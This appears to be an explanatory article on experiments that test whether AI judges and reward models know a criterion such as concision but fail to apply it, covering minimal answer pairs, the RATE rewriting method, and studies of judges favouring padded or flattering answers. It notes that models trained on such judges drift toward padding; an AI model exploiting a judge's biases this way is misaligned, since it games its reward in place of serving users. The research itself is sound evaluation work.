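# Experiments that test whether an AI judge knows a value it fails to apply when scoring

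## What it means for a judge to know a value and score against it

An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A generative judge writes its verdict in words, usually with a rationale, or stated reason, while a reward model outputs only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes generative judges as more interpretable because people can read their critiques.

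AI judges are used in both benchmarks and training. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early literacy, has three generative judges from three companies mark each short answer true or false with a written justification, and it computes accuracy directly from the majority verdicts. In training, a judge scores a model's answers, and the model is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either kind of judge may use a rubric, a written list of criteria, so *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) considers both together.

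A criterion is a property that should decide the score, such as accuracy or concision. A cue is a feature that should not affect it, such as padding, flattery or a label naming the author. Judges respond to cues more than their users would like. Evidently to limit this effect, the literacy benchmark removes a model's reasoning trace from the text before the judges see it, so that a long trace cannot dwarf the answer.

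### One wrong score and five explanations

In an invented example, a user asks what regular exercise is good for. One answer is a single sentence saying that exercise lowers the risk of heart disease and type 2 diabetes, strengthens muscles and bones, and tends to improve sleep and mood. The other congratulates the user on a wonderful question that shows real commitment to health, gives the same facts, repeats them in different words, and ends with encouragement. The rubric lists accuracy and concision. The judge gives the short answer 7 out of 10 and the padded one 9.

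The judge may lack concision as a criterion and treat a longer answer as a more complete one, which is a missing concept. It may have the criterion but not notice that this answer violates it, which is a missed detection. Or it may notice the violation but give a score that does not reflect it, which is a failure to apply.

The experimenter's view may also be the odd one. Some readers absorb a point better the second time, and a warm opening might help someone who dreads the gym. A judge that weighs or reads the criterion that way has a different standard, perhaps a reasonable one. The gap between 9 and 7 may also be noise, and scoring the same pair again may reverse the order. The noise floor is the rate at which verdicts change when the experimenter has changed nothing, and nobody can interpret a single flipped verdict without knowing that rate.

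These explanations agree about the score in front of us and disagree about what happens next.

| Explanation | Judge says which of two simple texts is more concise | Experimenter points out the padding, judge scores again | Rubric states how much concision counts, judge scores again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Near chance | Little change | Little change |
| Missed detection | Mostly right | Padded answer loses its lead | Little change |
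| Failure to apply | Mostly right | Padded answer keeps its lead | Padded answer keeps its lead |
| Different standard | Mostly right | Padded answer keeps its lead | Padded answer loses its lead |
| Plain noise | Mostly right | No steady change | No steady change |

Real judges won't fit the table neatly. A hint about padding can act as an instruction to mark it down, and a stated weight can prompt the judge to look for padding it had missed.

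Missed detection is especially hard to tell from failure to apply, because asking "is this answer padded?" directs the judge's attention to padding. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism of tests of moral competence in *Discerning What Matters*. Such tests rely on scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features, so they cannot show whether a model would have identified those features itself. A judge that agrees, when asked, that the exercise answer is padded may still have overlooked the padding while scoring. Better evidence comes from the scoring itself, either from a rationale that mentions the padding or from a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activations.

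Human graders often apply different standards too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar-exam essay 1, 7 and 8. The essay reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the section of the code that decided the case. The examiner who gave 1 treated that omission as fatal, while the one who gave 7 thought the reasoning implied the section. Three AI judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and they also noted the missing citation in their rationales. A researcher who treated the 1 as the correct score would conclude that the AI judges and the other two examiners had all made gross errors.

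Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides formulas for part of this. Let H be the share of padded answers that the judge marks down and F the share of unpadded answers that it marks down. With z converting a proportion into standard normal units, the judge's sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and its threshold for complaining is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Suppose two judges each mark down 30% of padded answers. If the first also marks down 28% of unpadded answers, its d′ is about 0.06 and its scores carry almost no information about padding. If the second marks down only 2% of unpadded answers, its d′ is about 1.5. The second judge distinguishes padded from unpadded answers fairly well but is lenient, which suggests that it has a different standard. A d′ near zero in the scores is harder to interpret, because the judge may lack the concept of padding, fail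 to detect padding in the answers, or completely fail to apply what it knows when scoring. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the calculation on a task other than scoring.

Sensitivity and threshold can also change together. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, shifts only the threshold, as payoffs do in human experiments. In 168,000 trials where three language models had to tell correct from incorrect facts, raising the temperature both shifted the threshold and increased sensitivity.

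### Why the cause matters

A remedy that works for one cause can be useless for another. If the judge lacks the concept, the natural remedy is to teach it the criterion. *JudgePanel* (2026) cites judges' systematic biases as the reason for dedicated judge training. If the judge has a different standard, the remedy is either to give it a rubric with explicit weights or to accept its standard. Averaging several verdicts reduces noise but does not correct a consistent bias.

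There is evidence that the right fix for missed detection depends on its cause. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared a judge that saw only a claim with the same judge given the source document, and the document helped on all eleven benchmarks. The study also coded 49 categories of fault in advance by how much of the evidence for the fault lies outside the answer. The judge's mean gain from the source was 0.21 when all the evidence lay outside the answer and −0.10 when all of it lay in the text. The padding in the exercise answer is all in the text, so a judge that rewards it already has everything it needs to notice it, and more documents would probably not help.

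When a judge knows a value but fails to apply it, explaining concision at greater length or pointing out the repeated sentences only tells it what it already knows. The fix has to change how the judge produces its score.

A model in training receives only the score, so if padded answers score higher, updates push it towards padding, whichever explanation of the judge's scoring is true. Even if the judge is applying a different but reasonable standard, the trained model can end up with far more repetition and warm openings than any reader would defend.

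### Knowing a value and caring about it

A value here is a criterion that people want a judge to uphold. Value knowledge is the judge's ability, shown in some suitable test, to tell which answer better meets that criterion. Scoring behavior is the set of scores or verdicts the judge gives when asked to grade in the ordinary way. Measuring either one doesn't require the judge to have anything like awareness. For example, a judge might compare 100 pairs of exercise answers that match in accuracy, with the order of the answers balanced. If it picks the shorter answer as the more concise in 95 pairs, it has value knowledge about concision. If it gives the shorter answer the higher score in only 40 of the 100 pairs, its scoring behavior goes against that knowledge.

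A judge cares about a value, in the sense that matters here, when the value drives what the judge does. Writers on machine morality make a similar distinction. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists moral judgment, the ability to evaluate a scenario, separately from moral motivation, which it defines as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from Haas and colleagues the worry about a facsimile, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Caring can also have a stronger meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. Experiments on judges don't need this stronger meaning, because they test whether the criterion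 affects the score.

A judge that can be exploited with padding may never have understood concision. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical basis for this explanation in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can rule out every human misunderstanding. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way people don't can still pass the keystone. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both generating and editing them. The classification rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, which means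 that 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on a little over a quarter of the examples. On this view, a judge that defines concision well but rewards padding does not understand concision.

The other answer is that the judge has the understanding, but it does not control the score. An example from Mancoridis and colleagues can also be read this way. GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that fail to rhyme, and then, when asked, seems to recognize that they do not. They take this combination as a sign of incoherence, since no human would answer that way. But the recognition at the end is correct, and the error is in the lines GPT-4o wrote.

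Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reused MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with scoring rubrics written by philosophers. On 100 cases, open-ended answers from three frontier models had earned 68% to 72% against those rubrics. When Zhu and Lazar had the models write their own rubrics instead, these covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. They attributed part of the remaining gap to the philosophers' rubrics, 44% of which broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting those rubrics raised model scores by 18.4 points on average.

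The rubric-writing result is somewhat suspect, however. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7%, close to GPT-5.4's 88.0%, while its open-ended answers scored only 54.1%. Either small models have had nearly all the relevant moral knowledge for years, or a model can easily match most of someone else's points by writing a long list, since extra entries aren't penalized. Zhu and Lazar treat writing a rubric as evidence of knowledge, and organizing an answer as a further ability.

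Part of the dispute is over the word "understanding", since one can always insist that understanding includes use. Experiments can settle how far a judge's recognition of a flaw such as padding extends. If the judge spots padding in new answers, under new wordings and in several kinds of test, it is hard to maintain that it lacks the concept. A judge that stops spotting padding when the experimenter rephrases the question had little knowledge to apply when scoring.

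### What a failed test shows

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Researchers dispute whether the distinction applies to language models. Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that it does not, because a person may recover from a slip given more time, whereas a model's behavior directly reflects its competence and more time does not help it. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without reference to human knowledge. It defines performance as how closely behavior meets some standard on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Its examples also contradict Katzir's point about time, because a model that fails a problem can solve it when allowed to generate a longer chain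 of reasoning first.

The experimental case began with grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also ask the model which word should come next, but this also tests whether it can interpret the question and report an answer. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods on six models and four tasks in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results, and the methods agreed less as the question became less like plain word prediction. When asked directly, models that scored above chance did better with two sentences side by side than with one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a direct question does not prove that a model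 lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed from child psychology the idea of an auxiliary task demand, a difficulty in a test that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Across 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they found that more demanding tests gave lower scores than less demanding ones. This gap tended to shrink as models grew, though the effect of size was not significant in reflective reasoning, one of the four domains. Within a single model, the less demanding test also revealed abilities earlier in training.

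Those were small or early models, and the ranking of methods has since changed. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on grammar. Models below 70 billion parameters were still more accurate when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones were more accurate when asked directly. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied emphasis, as in "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" against "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". The best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between two sentences, and was far above the accuracy of its probabilities. Pasternak argues that models seldom produce capitals or italics unprompted, which makes the probabilities less reliable. When he marked emphasis with random symbols instead, accuracy on probabilities dropped more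 than accuracy on the forced choice, as he had predicted. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as "not all" from "some" and reports that probabilities scored below questions for nearly every model.

If a judge is built on a large current model, a direct question about padding is now a fair test of what the judge knows. Small judges may still answer it poorly, and a reward model that outputs a number generally cannot answer it at all. For those judges, the experimenter has to use probes and minimal pairs, which are pairs of answers to the same question that differ in only one feature.

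Besides task demands, Millière and Rathkopf name two things that can hide competence. One is a limit on computation while the model is answering, which may affect a judge that must output a score with no room to reason. The other is interference, where a second process disrupts a working mechanism. A judge's failure to apply a value it knows could well be interference, with a response to flattery or length overriding a sound assessment of the text. The analogy with grammar is less apt here, because a linguist who wants to measure competence can set bad performance aside, but a model trained on a judge's scores learns from the judge's performance.

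Tests of whether a judge knows a value and tests of whether it applies that value should be run under matched conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which humans seemed to handle nested sentences better than models did. The humans had received training, and when Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the humans or better. Researchers would make the same mistake if they tested a judge's knowledge of concision with examples and a clear definition, tested its scoring with only a request for a number, and called the difference a failure to apply the value.

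### Knowledge that only one test finds

Even a sceptic who accepts all this could object that it makes hidden knowledge too easy to claim. A researcher could try many tests, treat the one on which the judge does well as the measure of competence, and dismiss every failure on the others as a failure of performance. The apparent knowledge may then be an artifact of the favorable test.

There is evidence for the objection. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI reviewers looked for faults that came from relying on a replaced clause in a document. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, one model caught 62% and another 76%, but the reviewers also flagged a large share of matched correct answers. When the complaint had to name the replaced clause and explain that it was no longer in force, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. This stricter rule is hard to apply reliably.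 A human annotator agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35 of 50 replies, mostly because it is hard to tell a wrong clause from a wrong reason. Similarly, a judge that calls the padded exercise answer "too long" may say the same of most answers.

The tests that seem to measure a model's knowledge most directly also have weaknesses. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on its message as well as its grammar, so comparing two sentences isolates grammar only when their messages are close. Probes often score highest. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues got 97% on syntax from probes and 56.1% from questions to the same models. But a probe is itself a trained classifier and can find patterns in random vectors, so He and colleagues corrected their scores against a random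 baseline. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes outperform probabilities, with only a moderate correlation between the two.

Millière and Rathkopf call both success and failure "defeasible evidence", which is a reasonable starting point for answering the sceptic. One favorable test supports a guess that the judge knows the value. That guess is better supported when tests with different weaknesses agree, because whatever inflates the result of a probe is unlikely to inflate the result of a forced choice as well, and neither result should depend on how fluently the judge writes a rationale. Five rewordings of one question share the same weaknesses, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

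The agreement also has to hold for each individual answer. Song and colleagues found that questions and probabilities both gave high accuracy, but the two methods agreed only weakly on individual items. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. Two tests can each show that a judge recognizes padding nine times in ten and still give different results on whether it recognized the padding in the exercise answer.

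## Pairs of answers that differ only in length or flattery

If a judge scores the padded exercise answer two points higher than the short one, the experimenter can't tell whether the praise, the repetition or the encouragement caused the difference. To make a minimal pair, the experimenter takes one answer, adds only the praise or only the repetition, and has the judge score both versions. If the gap persists over many pairs and in both orders of presentation, the added feature caused it.

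*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, called the "repetitive list" attack. The researchers picked 23 answers containing a numbered list from the answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the doubled list in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. As a control, the researchers also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always returned a tie. This shows that the judges didn't pick a winner regardless of what they read, but they may still have preferred the rephrased wording itself. Testing for that would require a third version with a reworded list of the original length. All three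 judges are long obsolete, but later experiments still follow the same plan.

### What correlations miss

Benchmarks already contain thousands of answers of different lengths, so checking whether judges favor the longer ones takes less work than rewriting answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench this way. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and no correlation reached 0.011. They recommend that people who validate judges stop treating verbosity as a leading concern under standard comparison prompts, but caution that they tried only one prompt and one measure.

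Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same judges on padded pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to elaborate without adding facts, expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. If a judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.44 means it picks the padded answer 72% of the time.

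| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict on natural answers (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the padded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Three judges clearly prefer padded answers when little else differs, though their verdicts on natural answers show no visible correlation with length. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. But the methods could give different results even with the same prompt, because natural answers that differ in length also differ in accuracy, coverage and which model wrote them. A judge that rewards length and penalizes mistakes may show no correlation with length if the longer answers in a benchmark contain more mistakes. Conversely, if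 the longer answers are better, a judge that responds only to quality will seem to reward length.

Soumik's figures are rough. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference. An earlier version of the analysis also confused length with position. It counted how often the judge chose a given slot, but the longer answer was in slot A in 34 pairs and in slot B in 16. The paper's summary claim that all five judges prefer the shorter answer is apparently left over from that count.

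Position matters more in minimal pairs than elsewhere because the answers themselves differ so little. Running a pair repeatedly in the same order does not expose the problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly (reliability 0.992), yet the answer in one slot won about 69% of comparisons when every pair appeared in both orders. An experimenter who estimated noise from repeated runs alone would think this judge nearly noiseless, and could then attribute its position preference to padding.

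### RATE: rewriting an answer twice

Writing minimal pairs by hand is slow, so most experimenters have a language model do it, and the model usually changes more than they asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. A judge that penalizes typos would then score the rewritten answer higher for a reason unrelated to the feature under test. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, rewrites every answer twice to correct for this.

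What they want to know is the average treatment effect of a feature on the score:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the score that a reward model gives to an answer y to a prompt x. The answers y(1) and y(0) are identical except that only y(1) has the feature. Nobody has such exact pairs, so Reber and colleagues approximate them. For length, they start with a short answer and proceed as follows.

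1. GPT-4o makes the answer longer, with the instruction to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o makes the longer version shorter again, with the same instruction.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers subtract: δ = R(long rewrite) − R(short rewrite). The original answer drops out of the comparison.
4. The mean of δ over all answers is the estimated effect.

If the original answer is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the short version, and δ is still the long rewrite's score minus the short rewrite's score. Reber and colleagues also report the averages for long and short originals separately, because adding a feature may raise the score by a different amount than removing it lowers it.

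One sample lists the advantages of solid-state drives. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave the original 0.134, the longer rewrite 0.174 and the shortened rewrite 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite would attribute 0.040 points to length, while comparing the two rewrites attributes only 0.010. The remaining 0.030 comes from changes that both rewrites share. In both, GPT-4o tidied the formatting and included a new remark that the drives suit compact devices.

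Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. Let W be the feature, Z everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ the side changes, such as corrected typos. One assumption is that the score is a sum, f(W, Z) + g(ξ), so that side changes do not interact with the feature. The difference between the rewrites is then

δ = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z) + g(ξ₁) − g(ξ₂)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the side changes in the long and the short rewrite. The other assumption is that ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, meaning that GPT-4o is no more likely to fix a typo when lengthening than when shortening. The two g terms then cancel on average, and the effect of the feature is left.

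They tested the method on cases where they knew the true answer. Whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its score, so they added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would have attributed the two-point difference to the vowel. As the researchers misspelled more words, both the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in average scores moved away from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and resampled film reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one was short. The plain difference in averages grew steadily, but RATE still found almost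 no effect of length.

For several leading reward models, the plain difference showed a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Comparing natural answers can therefore exaggerate a judge's sensitivity to length, as it did here, or hide it, as it may have for Llama 3.3 and the Gemini models.

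### Five features, seven judges and a human majority

RATE measures how much a feature changes the score, but it provides no baseline for comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) adds human verdicts on the same pairs. It studies five features: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with users and validating their views) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

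Each feature had 100 queries. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from anonymous models. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they took 78 research questions about language processing from an existing dataset and generated 22 more. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote that version to undo the change. The two rewrites formed the pair.

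Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. For four of the features, the judges were paid raters in the United States and the United Kingdom. The vagueness pairs needed expertise, so three of the researchers judged them, although they knew what the study was about.

The judges were four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, called Skywork, and three generative judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For pair i, let jᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers the answer with the amplified feature and 0 if it does not, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

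Skew = (1/N) Σ jᵢ

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |jᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the judge picks the altered answer, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. For a reward model, jᵢ is 1 when the altered answer gets the higher score.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. A strong preference for a feature is not necessarily an error by the human standard. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration on structure was only about 13%.

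The generative judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did, but their preferences still differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

### Equal rates can hide disagreement

A judge can match the human rate and still contradict people on many individual pairs, because skew measures only how often a preference occurs, not which pairs it occurs on. Suppose a judge prefers the padded answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 40. If the judge's 60 include all of the people's 40, the judge and people disagree on 20 pairs. If the judge prefers the padded answer in exactly the pairs where people reject it, they disagree on all 100. If their verdicts are unrelated, they disagree on about 52. In general, with skew s for the judge and h for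 people, miscalibration (the share of pairs on which they disagree) lies between |s − h| and the smaller of s + h and 2 − s − h.

When both rates are near one half, unrelated verdicts conflict about half the time, so the reward models' 40.6% conflict rate on sycophancy is not much better than no relation. This figure doesn't measure how the models respond to flattery, because the models and the human raters may be reacting to another difference between the rewrites, or the raters may have had no firm opinion.

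The agreement figures support the latter explanation for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and three-way splits, then scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three raters flipping coins would score 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. If a lone vote for a tie can count as the dissenting vote, random voting would score about 71%. Either way, the human majority on a given length pair is barely more stable than chance.

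As a group, the raters favored the shorter answer about two-thirds of the time, so their votes on length were not pure noise. But no second panel voted on the same pairs, so we don't know how often one human majority would have contradicted another. Even a judge that agreed with people as well as people agree with one another would show some of the measured miscalibration, possibly a lot of it.

Skew is therefore the more useful number for padding, but its ideal value is not obvious. A judge that always rejected the longer answer would have a skew of zero and would still contradict the majority on the 33.7% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

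### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the reward models' preferences partly to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs where only one answer was structured, the structured answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the experimental pairs, the features correlated at −0.12 on average with human preferences and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models seem to have learned a strong preference from a slight imbalance in the training data.

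They then tried to reduce this bias through training. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. With 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual examples per feature, the average gap between the models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

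| Feature | Change in skew, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

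For vagueness and jargon, the retrained models came closer to people on individual pairs as well as overall. For length, skew fell by 15.2 points but miscalibration fell by only 3.4. If every changed verdict moved from the longer answer to the shorter, about 9 of every 15 changes agreed with the human majority and 6 went against it. People preferred the shorter answer in two thirds of the pairs, so changing verdicts at random would have done about as well. The intervals are wide, but the models most likely learned to mark down longer answers in general, without getting better at recognizing when the extra words were useless.

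Before retraining, the reward models preferred the flattering answer less often than people did. Retraining seems to have pushed them further below the human rate, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection. They also retrained models on length, jargon and vagueness together, which reduced the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%.

The training examples were not minimal pairs, either. The answer with the added feature had already lost to the other, so a model could satisfy the new examples partly by relying on whatever had made that answer worse. The improvement also does not show why the original models erred. The skew would fall whether training gave a model a concept it lacked, made it more sensitive to a flaw, or changed how much weight it gave a flaw it already detected.

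### Padding that adds information

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used an instruction to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is hard to do without adding information. In the paper's example, the base answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, attributes the muscular gains to resistance training and links stress to cortisol. Its style is bloated, but it has useful information for someone who wants to start exercising, so a judge that prefers it may be rewarding the information.

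RATE removes this problem only when the added facts remain after the answer is shortened, as the remark about compact devices did. Often they won't, because a model tends to invent details when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The side changes then depend on the direction of the rewrite, but they must be the same in both directions to cancel.

Some experiments control the padding more tightly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to add sentences that are relevant but redundant, with no new information or change of style. Instead of using a rewriting model, *BabelJudge* (2026) appends sentences that the answer already contains, so it can't add new facts. But exact repetition is easy to detect, and a judge that penalizes it might still reward a fluent paraphrase, which is closer to what models produce in practice.

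Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass, measured with conditional entropy, usually grows with length. They had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 judge its own ordinary answers against altered versions. Answers pasted three times over and answers filled with broad, unrelated details both lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers GPT-4 wrote under instructions to be detailed beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

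So that judge did not reward length in itself. But the padding in that experiment was easy to spot, and in the pairs from *Judging the Judges*, some later models preferred elaborations that supposedly add no facts. Both results could hold if judges penalize obvious repetition but miss subtler repetition. One could test this by giving the same judge several versions of an answer, with padding that ranges from copied sentences to skilled paraphrase. If the judge penalized the copies and rewarded the paraphrases, it would be hard to argue that it doesn't value concision at all, and more likely that it failed to notice the paraphrased padding.

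Soumik tried to separate length from completeness by adding 25 pairs in which one answer was thorough and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which did not favor padded answers, can recognize missing content. The result is uninformative for the other three because, as Soumik acknowledges, a judge that merely counted words would also pass. A cleaner design would use three versions of each answer: a short one, a padded one, and one as long as the padded version but containing relevant facts instead of padding. Comparing the padded version with the short one would measure the effect of padding, and comparing it with the informative one would measure the effect of information at equal length.

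Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, statistically separated the effect of length from that of informativeness in judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o first decided which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. A judge's informativeness bias is its accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, this bias ranged from 40.6 to 60.2 points across four judges, and from 33.7 to 44.6 after the researchers equalized the lengths of the answers. Length therefore explains only part of the bias.

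Because these were natural answers, the result has some of the weaknesses of a correlation. The cases in which people preferred the less informative answer may have been harder for other reasons. Still, the result suggests a problem for experiments on padding, because a judge may respond to the appearance of information, which machine-written padding often has even when it adds nothing.

### Flattery that changes the answer

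Flattery is easier to isolate when it is plain praise. An experimenter can put "What a wonderful question" in front of the exercise answer and leave every fact in place. The sycophancy pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolate it less well. GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language, and the questions all expressed opinions. If the user suggests that modern art is lazy, an answer can hardly validate that view without conceding part of it, so the two answers differ in their claims about art as well as in tone.

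Generative judges may show the 75% to 85% preference because they favor praise, because they favor the opinions in the questions, or because they count taking the user's view seriously as part of a good answer. Testing praise and concession in separate pairs would help narrow down the explanation. Tone also complicates the comparison, because removing every trace of agreement from an answer can make it curt, and a judge may reasonably prefer a friendlier one.

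Rewriting can also fail in ways that only a reader would catch. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative sentiment, it wrote "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A rewrite that keeps the facts may still change fluency or style, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out about padding. Experimenters avoid this problem when they change only a label beside the answer, but testing praise or padding requires changing the answer itself.

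In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the second rewrite sometimes did more than undo the first. For vagueness, GPT-4o had to make the answer more precise and cover one aspect in greater depth, so the rewrite also added detail to the base answer. For structure, the appendix prints the second-rewrite instruction meant for sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs do not isolate structure.

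### A majority is not a standard

The error rates in these experiments all depend on how the right verdict is defined. In *Judging the Judges*, the right verdict on a padded pair is a tie, because the two answers contain the same facts. For the repetitive list, any verdict is right except a preference for the longer version. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the right verdict is whatever two of three raters preferred. A judge whose rubric lists concision should choose the shorter answer every time, but Soumik's scoring would count that as a bias of −1, the most extreme value possible.

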